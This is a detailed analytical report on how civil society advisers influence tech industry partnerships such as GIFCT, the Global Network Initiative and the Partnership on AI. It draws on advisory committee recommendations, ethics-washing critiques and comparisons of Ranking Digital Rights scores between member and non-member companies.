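The committee's own advice came from people who held seats on it. Its 2025 report gives a total of 31 recommendations for 2024 but does not list them. The 2023 report that contains them has 25 numbered items and five sub-points, which make 30, so the committee probably also counted one of the suggestions in the report's text. The table groups similar items.

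| The committee's advice | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make working groups produce usable tools, with more company participation | Done | The committee praised both changes |
| Give companies better reasons to join | Done | Advice service and members' portal, both launched in 2025 |
| Recruit more types of service | Done, in 2025 | Anthropic, GitHub, Roblox and SoundCloud joined |
| Put a smaller platform on the board by mid-2024 | Partly done | New rules in 2024, two elected companies for 2026 |
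| Reply in writing on which advice the board accepts, and why | Partly done | The board must give reasons for ignoring advice |
| Use the committee more in strategic decisions | Partly done | It contributed to the strategic plan for 2025–2027 |
| Say in writing whether GIFCT is a technology industry body or a multistakeholder one | Partly done | GIFCT calls itself "tech-led" and also claims a multistakeholder model |
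| Agree shared goals every year | Partly done | The committee matched its 2025 goals to GIFCT's plan |
| Hold quarterly joint meetings and exchange monthly updates | Partly done | The two bodies meet together, but monthly updates are unconfirmed |
| Assess members' ability to moderate content, beyond their human rights promises | Partly done | GIFCT searches applicants' platforms for extremist material, but no published condition covers moderation staff |
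| Discuss coming challenges in transparency reports | Partly done | The 2025 report looks ahead, but hardly mentions cuts in moderation |
| Recruit smaller platforms | Partly done | Some joined, with no significant change in the committee's view |
| Oversee what members do with working groups' results | Partly done | GIFCT used the results itself but has published little on members' use |
| Recruit higher-risk platforms | Not done | The committee found that the new members were not of this kind |
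| Widen the range of regions and languages | Not done | The committee saw no significant change |
| Hold board companies to the same standards as other members | Unknown | No published check on a board company |
| Consult the committee on membership decisions and share the reasons | Unknown | Happens in private, if at all |
| Give more notice and clearer instructions when asking for advice, and send one combined reply | Unknown | Private |
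| Hold regular meetings with the board chair and director, with fuller discussion | Unknown | Private |
| Involve the committee early in the yearly summit, plan it eight months ahead and make it more interactive | Unknown | The committee called the 2024 events successful but did not discuss their planning |
| Make clear how working groups get their topics | Unknown | No clear account |

The outcome of nearly half the individual items is unknown, mostly because they concern how the board treated the committee in private. In its 2025 report, the committee commended GIFCT for progress on "many" items, gave examples and described a few hurdles. It did not rate each item, which would have been a way to settle many of the unknown outcomes. The committee acknowledged that some hurdles were outside GIFCT's control, since the riskiest platforms may not want to join. For 2024, the committee reported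 seven new members and a total of 32, but GIFCT reported six and 33, which fits GIFCT's later figures better.

None of the committee's 31 recommendations was for a safeguard against wrongful removal. The committee wanted more members, better meetings and stronger moderation. In 2025 it also suggested that GIFCT reconsider limiting the database to groups on UN terrorist lists, and consult human rights organisations as it did so. According to GIFCT's own reports, the database had already moved beyond those lists. Almost all the advice on protecting lawful posts came from BSR. This is not surprising, because governments held up to eight seats on the committee and the large international rights organisations held none. The groups that stayed away in 2020 avoided endorsing GIFCT, but they probably also left fewer people inside to raise the issue they cared about most.

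For 2025 the committee cut its agenda to three priorities:

- Make membership more valuable to companies and recruit a wider range of them.
- Improve the tools that members use against extremist material.
- Identify new threats, partly through quarterly briefings.

The committee said that much of its earlier advice was still in progress and that a shorter list, tied closely to GIFCT's strategic plan, would build trust with the board and make progress measurable. Many advisory bodies would benefit from narrowing their advice in this way. But most of the measures attached to the new priorities concern the committee's own output, such as briefings for members and lists of companies to recruit. The committee had mostly dropped its demands about how the board uses advice. It became more useful to the companies and, judging by its written priorities, less of a check on them.

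The old complaint continued after the change. Jonathan Russell, the new chair, wrote in a letter in GIFCT's annual report for 2025 that the committee was "unanimous in its call for more dynamic and collaborative exchanges" with GIFCT and the board. His predecessor, Ghayda Hassan, had written more positively in the previous year's report that the three bodies were now mature and that the model had shaped policy. Both wrote for a GIFCT publication, so Russell's request probably reflects more frustration than its polite wording suggests.

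### Two more companies on the board

BSR found the founders-only board unsustainable and advised a review of multistakeholder decision-making, which would have been due in about 2023. In December 2025 GIFCT (2025) announced that its members had elected Discord and Twitch to the Operating Board for 2026. It said the change reflected one of the assessment's key recommendations, which it described as "to expand the Board beyond the four founding members".

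GIFCT's announcement repeats BSR's criticism of the old board but omits the remedy that BSR wanted it to consider. The recommendations in BSR's summary include a review of a multistakeholder board but do not mention adding companies. A reader who saw only the announcement would think that GIFCT had followed the advice. BSR asked only for a review, so GIFCT could have followed the advice by considering a multistakeholder board and rejecting it. But it does not appear to have published any such review or its reasons.

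GIFCT also said that the change echoed the committee's advice, which is a much fairer claim. The committee had asked for a smaller platform on the board. It wanted directors from outside the industry only if GIFCT decided to be a truly multistakeholder body, and GIFCT has since settled on calling itself "tech-led". But the result fell short of the advice. The new directors arrived about 18 months after the committee's mid-2024 deadline. Twitch belongs to Amazon and Discord has a very large user base, so neither has the limited resources that the committee wanted the board to understand. The committee also expected a board of five to seven members, but according to GIFCT's governance page, its rules allow only five. The three founders can therefore outvote the two elected companies if a simple majority decides.

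The committee may have hastened this change but did not originate it. In its 2023 report, the committee noted that the board's bylaws already called for more members and complained that the board had set no date for adding them. The committee made a specific request and the board acted on it, which establishes the first two links in the chain of proof, but the companies had promised the change before the committee asked.

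### What companies did in order to join

Companies that want to join GIFCT must meet six conditions. They must:

1. publicly ban terrorist or violent extremist activity
2. handle users' reports and appeals
3. be willing to explore technical tools against such activity
4. publish regular transparency reports
5. publicly commit to human rights in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the main international standard for companies
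6. support civil society groups that challenge extremism.

GIFCT's staff help applicants to fill any gaps, and the board takes part in the final decision. The six human rights commitments and three first transparency reports of 2025 came from platforms that were seeking or already held membership, compared with four of each in 2024. GIFCT had 44 member companies by November 2026 (GIFCT, 2026).

This is better evidence of changed company conduct than anything in the two tables, because companies had to act before they got what they wanted. The human rights commitments are the more persuasive half of the evidence, because few laws would make a small video or gaming service publish a commitment to the UN principles. GIFCT gives only totals, so outsiders cannot identify the companies and compare their old and new policies. It also does not say how many companies introduced or improved an appeals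 process, although appeals would help wrongly censored users more than either document.

The civil society members are harder to credit with the membership conditions, which seem to be older than their advice. Under its 2021 terms, the committee was to evaluate conditions already in place, and BSR advised GIFCT to "refine" its existing human rights conditions. The companies had the power to set the conditions, and in 2024 the Operating Board, then made up only of founders, adopted a consolidated set of membership policies. GIFCT reports that feedback from members and outsiders informed the policies behind its advice service, but does not report who suggested what. The companies may originally have copied ideas from rights groups, but public documents do not show this.

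Outsiders had a clearer role in applying the conditions. BSR carried out human rights reviews for 11 platforms in 2024 and five companies in 2025. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps small platforms deal with terrorist material, advised applicants until GIFCT redesigned the process in 2024. BSR could tell a company that its draft commitment was too vague, and the company had a reason to listen. But BSR did this as a contractor, not as a civil society member, and GIFCT planned to take over the work from 2026.

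### X leaves

The conditions give GIFCT much less power over companies that have already joined. In 2023 the committee warned that some members had sharply reduced their ability to moderate content, and that some were "not meeting the basic commitment" to address extremist material. It recommended that GIFCT apply the same standards to board companies as to other members. The committee named no company, but X was an obvious candidate, because it sat on the board as a founder and Elon Musk had drastically cut its staff after buying it in October 2022.

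GIFCT seems to have taken no public action against any member. X had left the board by March 2025, when the committee recorded its departure, and it gave up its membership that year. GIFCT said that X wanted to concentrate on its own safety work, and thanked it for its contributions. X was then no longer on the list of companies using the hash database.

Since then, GIFCT has described a firmer role for the committee's successors. Its 2025 call for applicants, *Membership, Independent Advisory Committee*, lists evaluating whether member companies keep their commitments among the committee's duties. The 2021 terms did not spell out this duty. The call still names Twitter as one of the companies governing GIFCT. Neither the committee nor GIFCT appears to have said whether X met the conditions when it left.

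## How companies and partnerships cited their civil society members

GIFCT's outside advisers had little visible effect on its largest member companies, but a company can gain legitimacy from having advisers without taking their advice. The most direct evidence of this is what companies and partnerships have said in public. They often presented membership as a credential and occasionally credited it with a particular change. No company seems to have told lawmakers outright that membership made a law unnecessary, although critics believe companies joined to give that impression.

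### Membership as a credential

Google cited the talks that led to GNI before GNI existed. On 20 May 2008, its deputy general counsel, Nicole Wong, defended the company's censored Chinese search engine before a Senate subcommittee. In *Testimony of Nicole Wong*, Wong (2008) reminded the senators that Google had promised Congress in 2006 to work with other companies on shared principles for countries that restrict the internet. She said that companies, human rights groups, investors and academics had now been meeting for more than 18 months, and that Google's staff had put in hundreds of hours. The group had not yet agreed on any principles, so Google could cite only the effort it had put in and who was taking part.

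In March 2010, Google's Wong told a Senate hearing that companies could help fight censorship by joining GNI, Voice of America reported. She made the same case to the House eight days later and thanked lawmakers for urging more companies to join, according to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' transcript, *The Google Predicament* (2010).

The House hearing also exposed the weakness of the credential. Congressman Chris Smith read out press reports of remarks by Steve Ballmer, the chief executive of Microsoft, another founding member. Ballmer had reportedly suggested that Google's decision to stop censoring its Chinese results was irrational, and called the United States "the most extreme when it comes to free speech". Wong said this did not match three years of conversations at GNI. Rebecca MacKinnon, an academic who had helped to found GNI, was also puzzled, but added that Microsoft's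 working-level staff were trying to bring more transparency and human rights assessments to its business in China. She may well have been right about the staff, and she was not excusing Ballmer. Still, a non-company member was vouching for a company in Congress while a congressman attacked its chief executive, which is a clear example of the legitimacy effect.

GIFCT promises members more credibility "with policymakers, users, and civil society" in the first item on its list of benefits, above the hash database. This treats civil society as an audience for the company to impress, and GIFCT does not say that the credibility comes from its advisers. Two companies endorsed GIFCT in the same report. TikTok's Valiant Richey said that membership would strengthen the company's defences through expert insights and intelligence-sharing, and YouTube's Leslie Miller praised the "multi-stakeholder-informed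 findings" of the working groups. Neither named an outside group or anything that their company had changed.

### Changes credited to membership

GNI's claims are more specific, but its staff usually make them on the companies' behalf. In November 2026 Anjum reported that Verizon carries out its GNI commitments through a team of lawyers and international guidelines that require a human rights review of high-risk police demands. She also said that Zoom assesses the privacy effects of its AI features as part of its GNI work. Anyone could ask these companies whether the procedures exist. But Anjum credits GNI's principles, not a request from a civil society member. A telecoms company with customers abroad would also need some procedure for foreign police demands anyway.

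In 2008 Wong avoided giving GNI's founders this kind of credit. She described the planned principles as consistent with Google's existing practice of assessing human rights risks before entering a new market. This made Google look responsible, but if she was right, the talks had changed little about that practice.

The case studies that companies wrote for the Partnership on AI fall between citing a credential and making a specific claim. No company statement about any of the three partnerships seems to name a civil society member whose request the company met. Confidentiality may explain this at GNI. Companies also have little to gain from saying that they changed a policy because a rights group found it inadequate.

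### Membership and the threat of legislation

In 2010, lawmakers treated membership as an alternative to law. Howard Berman, who chaired the House committee, regretted that many companies had not joined GNI and said that "as a result, we may consider legislation". In the Senate, Dick Durbin complained that the industry, "with a few notable exceptions", seemed unwilling to regulate itself. Datamation reported that he promised a bill under which internet companies that did not make a reasonable effort to protect human rights could be sued or prosecuted. The exceptions presumably included Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, whose commitments to join GNI he had secured at the 2008 hearing.

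Similarly, MacKinnon put corporate responsibility first and said that a law might be needed "if companies fail to take voluntary action". But she asked Congress to act immediately to make it easier for victims to sue companies that helped governments violate their rights.

Wong did not use GNI as an argument against a bill in her opening remarks. Robert Holleyman, head of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, came closest to that argument. When Berman asked why more of the alliance's members had not joined GNI, Holleyman answered that GNI's founders had designed it for internet service providers and that other companies were working with another voluntary programme, a United Nations scheme he called the "U.N. Compact".

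Smith's bill, the Global Online Freedom Act, would have required companies to disclose what they censored and to keep data that identified users out of the reach of repressive governments. It never became law. GNI may have made the bill seem less urgent, but Smith first wrote it in 2006, two years before GNI launched, and it had already failed once.

### The ethics-washing argument

Critics call the wider pattern ethics-washing, which Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, defines as adopting the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation without committing to ethical behaviour. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, called ethics "the new 'industry self-regulation'". He described a member of DeepMind's ethics team who stressed at a conference how ethically the company behaved, but blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million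 people's health data with DeepMind without a legal basis. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, summarised the complaint in the literature as ethics becoming "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint".

Green offers more evidence about companies' motives than about results. Alphabet, Google's parent, and Microsoft both told investors in official filings that products seen as unethical could damage their reputations and finances. An ethnographic study of Silicon Valley found that visible seriousness about ethics mattered more than changes to products. Green writes that the Partnership on AI's civil society partners "do not appear to have significant influence", but his source is Access Now's resignation statement, so his judgement adds no independent evidence.

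Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) also accepts much of the criticism. The 2022 version, in *Technology Ethics in Action*, lists the Partnership among companies' efforts to shape debate about AI and describes it as funded only by industry. That description of its funding was wrong by 2025, when philanthropy supplied nearly half of the Partnership's money.

The most detailed case against the Partnership is *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019) by Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, which was a member. Ochigame describes a dispute over a Californian law that would end cash bail and expand the use of software that scores the risk of releasing defendants before trial. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement for the state's Judicial Council. The draft set out minimum requirements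 for using the software responsibly, such as better data and training. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed using it at all, partly because it learns from arrest records that reflect biased policing.

One colleague wrote in an internal email that the presence of MIT and the American Civil Liberties Union "practically ends up serving a legitimating function", and that no non-profit had any power in the Partnership. After the criticism, staff added a sentence to the final statement saying that many experts thought nobody could justly be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame considered this a meek concession and pointed out that it barely affected the big companies, since none sold such software.

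That last point also weakens Ochigame's case, because commercial interest is a less obvious reason for the cautious draft if the companies had no product to protect. The staff may just have wanted wording that a divided membership could accept. Facial recognition would be a better test, because several member companies sold it and the Partnership took no position on whether police should use it. While some American cities were banning it, Microsoft lobbied for milder rules, such as tests for bias. Ochigame argues more broadly that companies would rather debate how to adjust a technology than whether to allow it. The episode supports this, though it does not show that the Partnership delayed any law.

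Experiments provide some evidence that voluntary schemes can weaken demand for government regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2017), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

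Berman's reaction fits that condition, since GNI had three large companies in 2010 and he gave the absence of the others as a reason to legislate. The Partnership on AI, whose founders included most of the leading American AI companies, might be better placed to make a law seem unnecessary. However, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023) reports experiments in which voluntary corporate efforts had no effect on support for regulation. To give an effect the best chance of appearing, the researchers then tried a less familiar issue, insecticides that harm bees, and told participants that the non-profit Friends of the Earth backed Walmart's efforts. They expected the endorsement to make the company more credible, as critics say rights groups do for technology companies.

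Wagner proposed six minimum tests for voluntary schemes rather than dismissing them all as shams. The tests include early and regular participation by outsiders, independent oversight, openness about the reasons for decisions, and clarity about what happens when commitments conflict with the law. GNI does well on participation and oversight but badly on openness, while the Partnership on AI and GIFCT both lack independent oversight of their member companies. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people in industry, activism and academia and also found considerable variation in how companies use ethics, so a verdict on one partnership may not apply to the others.

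### Whether the threat to leave works

The main reply to the critics is that a company that cares about its reputation, whatever its motives, risks harm to it if a rights group withdraws its name. The filings that Green cites as evidence of shallow motives are also evidence that companies fear being thought unethical. Bietti makes a related point when she warns against "ethics bashing", by which she means dismissing ethics as a mere substitute for law. She judges an ethics board by whether its decisions can constrain the company, which a diverse membership does not establish.

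A threat to leave works only if the member is willing to carry it out. In December 2018 Ochigame and colleagues urged Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, to leave the Partnership, say so publicly and form a rival alliance. Ito agreed with much of the criticism and wrote to the co-chair of a hedge fund that the Partnership's people "water down stuff we try to say" about risk scores. But the lab stayed, and by Ochigame's account Ito was seeking money from technology and finance executives at the time. A member that depends on such funders also has a reputation and an income to protect, and the companies probably know it. The concession on the bail statement came from criticism inside the Partnership, not from a threat to leave.

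None of the exits from GNI and the Partnership on AI visibly changed what a company did, and the refusal to join GIFCT's advisory committee led at most to a review of GIFCT itself. There seems to be no public case of a company changing a product or policy after a member threatened to leave one of the three partnerships. Private threats may have succeeded without anyone reporting them.

Departures may put little pressure on companies because partnerships can survive them, as GIFCT did when it filled its committee without the rights groups. A brief from the Scholars Strategy Network describes other limits of outside pressure. Journalists prefer stories about famous companies, which may not be the worst offenders. Activist groups that become good at publicity may also neglect the slow work of checking what companies do, and companies then learn that superficial commitments are enough.

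Lawmakers had more success. Congress drew Google's promise in 2006 and helped bring three companies into GNI in 2008, five months before its launch. Durbin was only partly responsible, since the talks were already well advanced. Later threats achieved less, presumably because companies saw that no law had followed. At the end of 2016, more than six years after Berman and Durbin had spoken of legislation, GNI still had only five company members.

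### From voluntary work to European law

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) did not try to stop European lawmakers from passing the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to its *Statement on the Release of Digital Services Act Risk and Audit Reports*, GNI took part in consultations on the law from the start. It warned that parts of the law might overreach, but it supported requiring companies to find and reduce risks to human rights. *GNI Submission on the DSA Delegated Regulation on Independent Audits* (2023) repeated this support when the European Commission was drafting the rules for auditing the largest platforms. These documents show that GNI took part in the consultations, but not that its advice changed the law.

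The Global Network Initiative (GNI) was more enthusiastic about the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which requires large companies to look for and address human rights harms connected with their business. In a statement, it asked EU lawmakers to pass the directive and to make companies consider how customers use their products as well as how suppliers behave. This counts against the claim that such bodies exist to prevent binding rules, since companies hold about half of GNI's board seats. But GNI also asked for the law to encourage companies to join credible multistakeholder bodies, which would bring it members. It accepted that joining should not release a company from its own duty to investigate. We cannot infer from GNI's position what Google or Meta asked for when they lobbied by themselves.

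GNI also says that its voluntary work prepared companies for these laws. *Adapting the GNI Assessments for Mandatory Due Diligence Regulations* (Aung, 2024) reports that several assessments in the previous cycle supported this. In GNI's *Summary* of its 2023 learning forum, an accredited assessor similarly expected compliance to be easier for companies that already investigated their human rights risks voluntarily. Anjum gives the example of Google, which built the requirements of the Digital Services Act into existing risk procedures that GNI's principles had influenced. Anjum also cites the Wikimedia Foundation, which based its first risk assessment under the Act partly on a human rights assessment from 2020. The 2020 assessment came five years before Wikimedia's first GNI assessment, so GNI's influence on it is uncertain.

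These claims are plausible, because the law and GNI's principles draw on the same United Nations and OECD standards and have many of the same requirements. But this makes GNI's contribution hard to isolate, since a company outside GNI that followed the UN standards would have been prepared too. The people making the claims work for GNI or carry out its assessments, and they credit its framework as a whole, not its civil society members.

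Others are less positive about the move from voluntary practice to law. Tech Policy Press' *From Soft Law to Hard Law* (2024) describes how human rights impact assessments, which technology companies had used voluntarily for over a decade, became closely tied to regulation in the EU and Britain. CELE's *The Bleak Future of Human Rights Impact Assessments in the Technology Sector* argues that the earlier voluntary standards existed because states could not agree on a binding treaty, and that they offered no clear accountability. It also asks whether these assessments can survive the Digital Services Act. Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025) found that even the Act's formally voluntary codes of conduct can have legal consequences in practice.

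The new laws could also make membership a more valuable credential. Aung encourages companies to cite their GNI assessments to regulators as evidence that they manage risks to free expression and privacy, even under laws that do not mention such schemes, such as Australia's Online Safety Act. GNI accepts evidence of legal compliance in its own assessments only if the legal requirement directly matches GNI's and the independent check of the company's work dates from the same period as the assessment. Regulators would be wise to be at least as strict about accepting GNI assessments, because they can see so little of them.

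## Comparisons of member companies with non-members

GNI assesses only its member companies, so its assessments cannot show whether those companies would have improved anyway. The best public data for comparing them with non-members come from Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), a non-profit that scores large technology and telecoms companies on their published policies. There seems to be no similar ranking for the subjects the Partnership on AI and GIFCT work on. Telecoms companies that joined GNI had higher early RDR scores than those that did not, but most of the difference comes from one company, and RDR gives some points for membership itself.

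### How Ranking Digital Rights scores companies

RDR's researchers read what a company publishes and check it against a fixed list of indicators in three categories: governance, freedom of expression and privacy. They look, for example, for a board that oversees human rights or figures on government orders to block websites. The current telecoms edition has 58 indicators, according to World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index*. For each telecoms company, researchers examine the parent, one operating company (normally in the parent's home country) and that operating company's services. A score measures what a company promises and discloses, mostly to customers at home.

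Rebecca MacKinnon, who had helped found GNI, also founded RDR. It began at New America, a US think tank, and moved in January 2024 to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on social and environmental issues. It has since become independent again (Ranking Digital Rights, *RDR embraces autonomy and community power*) and plans to examine generative AI companies too.

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) last ranked platforms in April 2025, and for the third time in a row no company scored above 50 out of 100 (*2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts*, 2025). Three members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) led, with Microsoft at 50, Alphabet at 49 and Meta at 47. Apple and the South Korean company Kakao followed at 44, and TikTok's owner ByteDance at 43. None of these three appears in any of GNI's assessment cycles, and their average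 is five points lower than the members'. Twitter, which GNI has never assessed either, had long held first place but fell to seventh after Elon Musk bought it, the largest drop RDR has recorded. The change of owner affected Twitter's score by far more than the five points separating the two groups.

Ranking Digital Rights published its latest telecoms edition in June 2026. The 12 companies averaged 34, up from 29 in 2022 (*Executive Summary*, 2026). Only two of them, Telenor (38) and Orange (36), still belong to GNI. Their average of 37 is slightly above the other ten companies' average of 33, but the five highest-scoring companies are all outside GNI, and three of them are former members.

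GNI has used the index to recruit. In Global Network Initiative's *GNI Companies Again Top Ranking Digital Rights 2017 Corporate Accountability Index* (2017), its chair told companies that if they joined, "your users and your company will benefit". A year later, Global Network Initiative's *2018 Corporate Accountability Index Highlights Good Practices by GNI Companies* (2018) reported that GNI members held the top seven scores for governance. However, it also notes that RDR's standards build partly on GNI's own principles. Members had therefore already agreed to much of what RDR was looking for.

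### The telecoms that joined in 2017

A single year's ranking cannot show whether membership improved companies' practices or whether companies with better practices were more likely to join. Comparing a company's scores from before and after it joined can help. Seven telecoms companies became observers of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in early 2016 and full members in March 2017. Only three of them, Telefónica, Vodafone and Orange, were in the 2017 ranking by Ranking Digital Rights (RDR). Telenor's scores seem to start in 2019, and Millicom, Nokia and Telia are not in RDR's telecoms rankings.

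Most of the scores below come from Ranking Digital Rights' company pages *Telefónica, S.A*, *Vodafone Group Plc*, *Orange S.A*, *AT&T Inc* and *MTN Group Limited*. The rest come from Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *2017 corporate accountability index evaluates 22 companies on their commitments* (2017), Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights* (2026) and a summary by Ranking Digital Rights (2018). All three editions of the index used 35 indicators, so the scores are roughly comparable.

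| Company | Joined GNI in 2017 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | Change, 2017–18 | Change, 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telefónica | Yes | 33 | 41 | 57 | +8 | +24 |
| Vodafone | Yes | 48 | 52 | 52 | +4 | +4 |
| Orange | Yes | 32 | 33 | 36 | +1 | +4 |
| AT&T | No | 48 | 49 | 48 | +1 | 0 |
| MTN | No | 15 | 16 | 16 | +1 | +1 |
| América Móvil | No | 21 | 21 | – | 0 | – |
| Axiata | No | 13 | 14 | – | +1 | – |
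| Etisalat | No | 8 | 8 | – | 0 | – |
| Ooredoo | No | 5 | 5 | – | 0 | – |

After one year, the three joiners had gained an average of 4.3 points (8, 4 and 1) and the six others an average of 0.5 (1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0), a difference of 3.8 points. After two years, the joiners had gained an average of 10.7 points (24, 4 and 4). Only two of the others have a 2019 score here, and they had gained an average of 0.5 (0 and 1), so the difference was 10.2 points.

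Telefónica accounts for most of this. Without it, the joiners gained four points each in two years, 3.5 more than AT&T and MTN.

Changes in scoring also affect the result. RDR later adjusted some 2017 scores to match its 2018 evaluation. In TelecomTV's *Telefónica leads the Digital Rights Ranking index 2019* (2019), Telefónica reported a two-year rise of 21.7 points, which implies a starting score of about 35 instead of 33. With a starting score of about 35, the joiners' average gain falls from 10.7 to 9.9 points.

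A more serious problem is that RDR gives credit for GNI membership. AT&T and several of the joiners had belonged to the Telecommunications Industry Dialogue, a group of telecoms companies that became inactive in March 2017. Most of its members moved to GNI, but AT&T did not and lost points on stakeholder engagement as a result, according to RDR's *AT&T, Inc*. RDR's *Telefónica, S.A* (2018) reports that Telefónica gained on the same indicator because it had joined.

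If all 35 indicators count equally, one indicator can move a company's total by at most 2.9 points (100 ÷ 35). Suppose Vodafone and Orange each gained the full 2.9 points by joining and AT&T lost the full 2.9 by staying out. Without these changes, Vodafone and Orange would have gained 1.1 points each, and AT&T and MTN an average of about 2, so the joiners' advantage would disappear. The real effect was probably smaller, because RDR had already given some credit for the Industry Dialogue. Membership points could still explain much of the modest gains at Vodafone and Orange, but not Telefónica's rise of more than 20 points.

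Telefónica is therefore the company that GNI is most likely to have influenced. In the 2018 edition it improved on five of the six governance indicators, including staff training and impact assessments. It also disclosed more about how it handled government orders to block content, shut down networks or hand over user data. GNI focuses mainly on these subjects, and the improvements came within about a year of Telefónica becoming a full member. However, the scores do not show whether a civil society member asked for any of the changes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also took effect in May 2018, when all large European companies were rewriting their privacy policies.

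The starting scores show the selection effect. In 2017, before any telecoms company was a full member, the three joiners averaged 37.7 and the six others 18.3. All three joiners were European and none of the others was. Deutsche Telekom would have been a useful European comparison, but it has no 2017 score. In 2019 it scored 44 without having joined GNI, eight points more than Orange.

AT&T and Vodafone are the closest match, as both started with a score of 48. Two years later Vodafone was four points ahead, but by 2026, after Vodafone had left GNI, it scored 39 and AT&T scored 38.

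The comparison could also understate GNI's influence. RDR published the 2017 scores in the month the telecoms became full members. By then they had spent a year as observers and longer in the Industry Dialogue. If they improved their policies in order to join, their starting scores already include that improvement. RDR published an earlier edition in November 2015, but its published series of company scores begins in 2017.

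### Companies that stayed in GNI and companies that left

The scores from 2019 and 2026 are not comparable, because in 2020 RDR added indicators on targeted advertising and algorithmic systems. Vodafone fell from 52 to 42 that year and AT&T from 48 to 37, which probably reflects the new questions more than worse policies. Companies with very low scores had less room to fall, so the change also helped them relative to those at the top. But the editions since 2020 are similar enough for a second comparison, this time including companies that left.

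| Company | GNI membership | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 | Change, 2022–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Member since 2017 | 27 | 26 | 36 | +10 |
| Telenor | Member since 2017 | 37 | 35 | 38 | +3 |
| Telefónica | Left in 2022 | 49 | 57 | 57 | 0 |
| Vodafone | Left in 2024–25 | 42 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| MTN | Joined in 2022, left in early 2026 | 23 | 34 | 42 | +8 |
| AT&T | Did not join | 37 | 40 | 38 | −2 |
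| Deutsche Telekom | Did not join | 34 | 35 | 40 | +5 |

The two companies that stayed gained an average of 6.5 points after 2022. Telefónica and Vodafone, which left, lost an average of one point, and the two that never joined gained an average of 1.5. This is weaker evidence for GNI's influence than it appears, because Orange gained mainly from new advertising policies, a commitment to treat internet traffic equally and clearer rules on keeping customers' data, while GNI works mainly on government demands. Orange did not improve its governance disclosures, where GNI's influence would be most likely to appear.

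Vodafone's decline is more clearly linked to GNI, though part of it came from RDR lowering the company's marks for due diligence and engagement because it had left. Vodafone also disclosed less about GNI's central subject. It stopped explaining the legal basis on which it may comply with censorship demands, although it had promised to keep applying GNI's principles after leaving. Telefónica's score stayed at 57 only because RDR's revised scoring of several items offset the company's weaker disclosures.

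MTN and América Móvil provide the most useful comparison in the later years. Both started with low scores, and each published its first transparency report in time for the 2022 edition, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2022). MTN, which joined GNI that year, gained 11.4 points in that edition, while América Móvil, which did not join, gained 8.5. From 2017 to 2026, MTN rose by 27 points, from 15 to 42, and América Móvil by 20, from 21 to 41. Some of the seven-point difference in gains comes from credit for GNI membership, which RDR still gave MTN in 2026 because the company had left GNI after the research cut-off date.

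América Móvil also adopted a global policy on government censorship demands, including a commitment to push back against inappropriate ones (Ranking Digital Rights, 2026). This policy is very close to what GNI asks of its members. MTN might well have done much of this without joining, so the comparison suggests that membership had a small effect at most.

RDR may have had some influence on these companies even though it had no seat in any partnership. In 2022 it recommended that Telefónica improve its security practices. The company then disclosed that it monitored employees' access to user data and promised not to sue people who reported security flaws. MTN also acted on several RDR recommendations. The requests and responses are public, but the companies may have had other reasons to act.

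New laws and investor pressure are other possible explanations for many of the gains. RDR attributes the progress of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to a Chinese regulatory crackdown and pressure from international investors. It also suggests that an EU directive on sustainability reporting, adopted around the start of 2023, helped raise the governance scores of telecoms in Africa, Asia and Latin America. A company outside GNI could gain many points by preparing for such rules.

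### Larger studies from other industries

Three telecoms companies are too few for a statistical estimate. Scholars have studied larger samples of companies in older voluntary schemes, above all the United Nations Global Compact, which a software lobbyist cited to Congress in 2010 as an alternative to GNI. Companies in the Compact promise to follow principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to report their progress each year. The Compact can remove members that do not report, but nobody inspects how members behave.

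Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, compared the human rights and environmental performance of members and non-members among about 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. They used several statistical methods to account for companies choosing whether to join. Members improved only on superficial measures and did worse than non-members on the costly ones. They concluded that members could enjoy the goodwill of joining without making expensive changes, because nobody was checking.

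Li and Wu (2020) partly disputed this in *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?* They counted harmful incidents reported at companies before and after they joined the Compact, which measures conduct more directly than a rating of policies does. Privately owned companies had fewer incidents after joining, but publicly listed companies did not. Most of the technology and telecoms companies in GNI are listed, so this finding gives little reason for optimism about them. However, GNI has an outside assessor, unlike the Compact, and Berliner and Prakash attributed their own result to the Compact's lack of monitoring.

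*Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights* (Anner, 2012) analysed 805 factory audits that the Fair Labor Association carried out from 2002 to 2010. Inspectors focused much more on violations of rules on wages, hours and safety than on violations of workers' rights to form unions, bargain and strike. Anner argued that companies gain legitimacy by addressing wages, hours and safety, whereas independent unions would reduce their control. The sample contains no factories outside the scheme, so the study cannot show whether membership improved conditions.

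*Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) followed conditions over time at suppliers to Nike, one of the association's members. It used Nike's own audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries and found that monitoring alone achieved limited results. *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (Kuruvilla, 2021) largely agrees, finding little sustained improvement after more than two decades of such programmes, based on data from companies and auditors.

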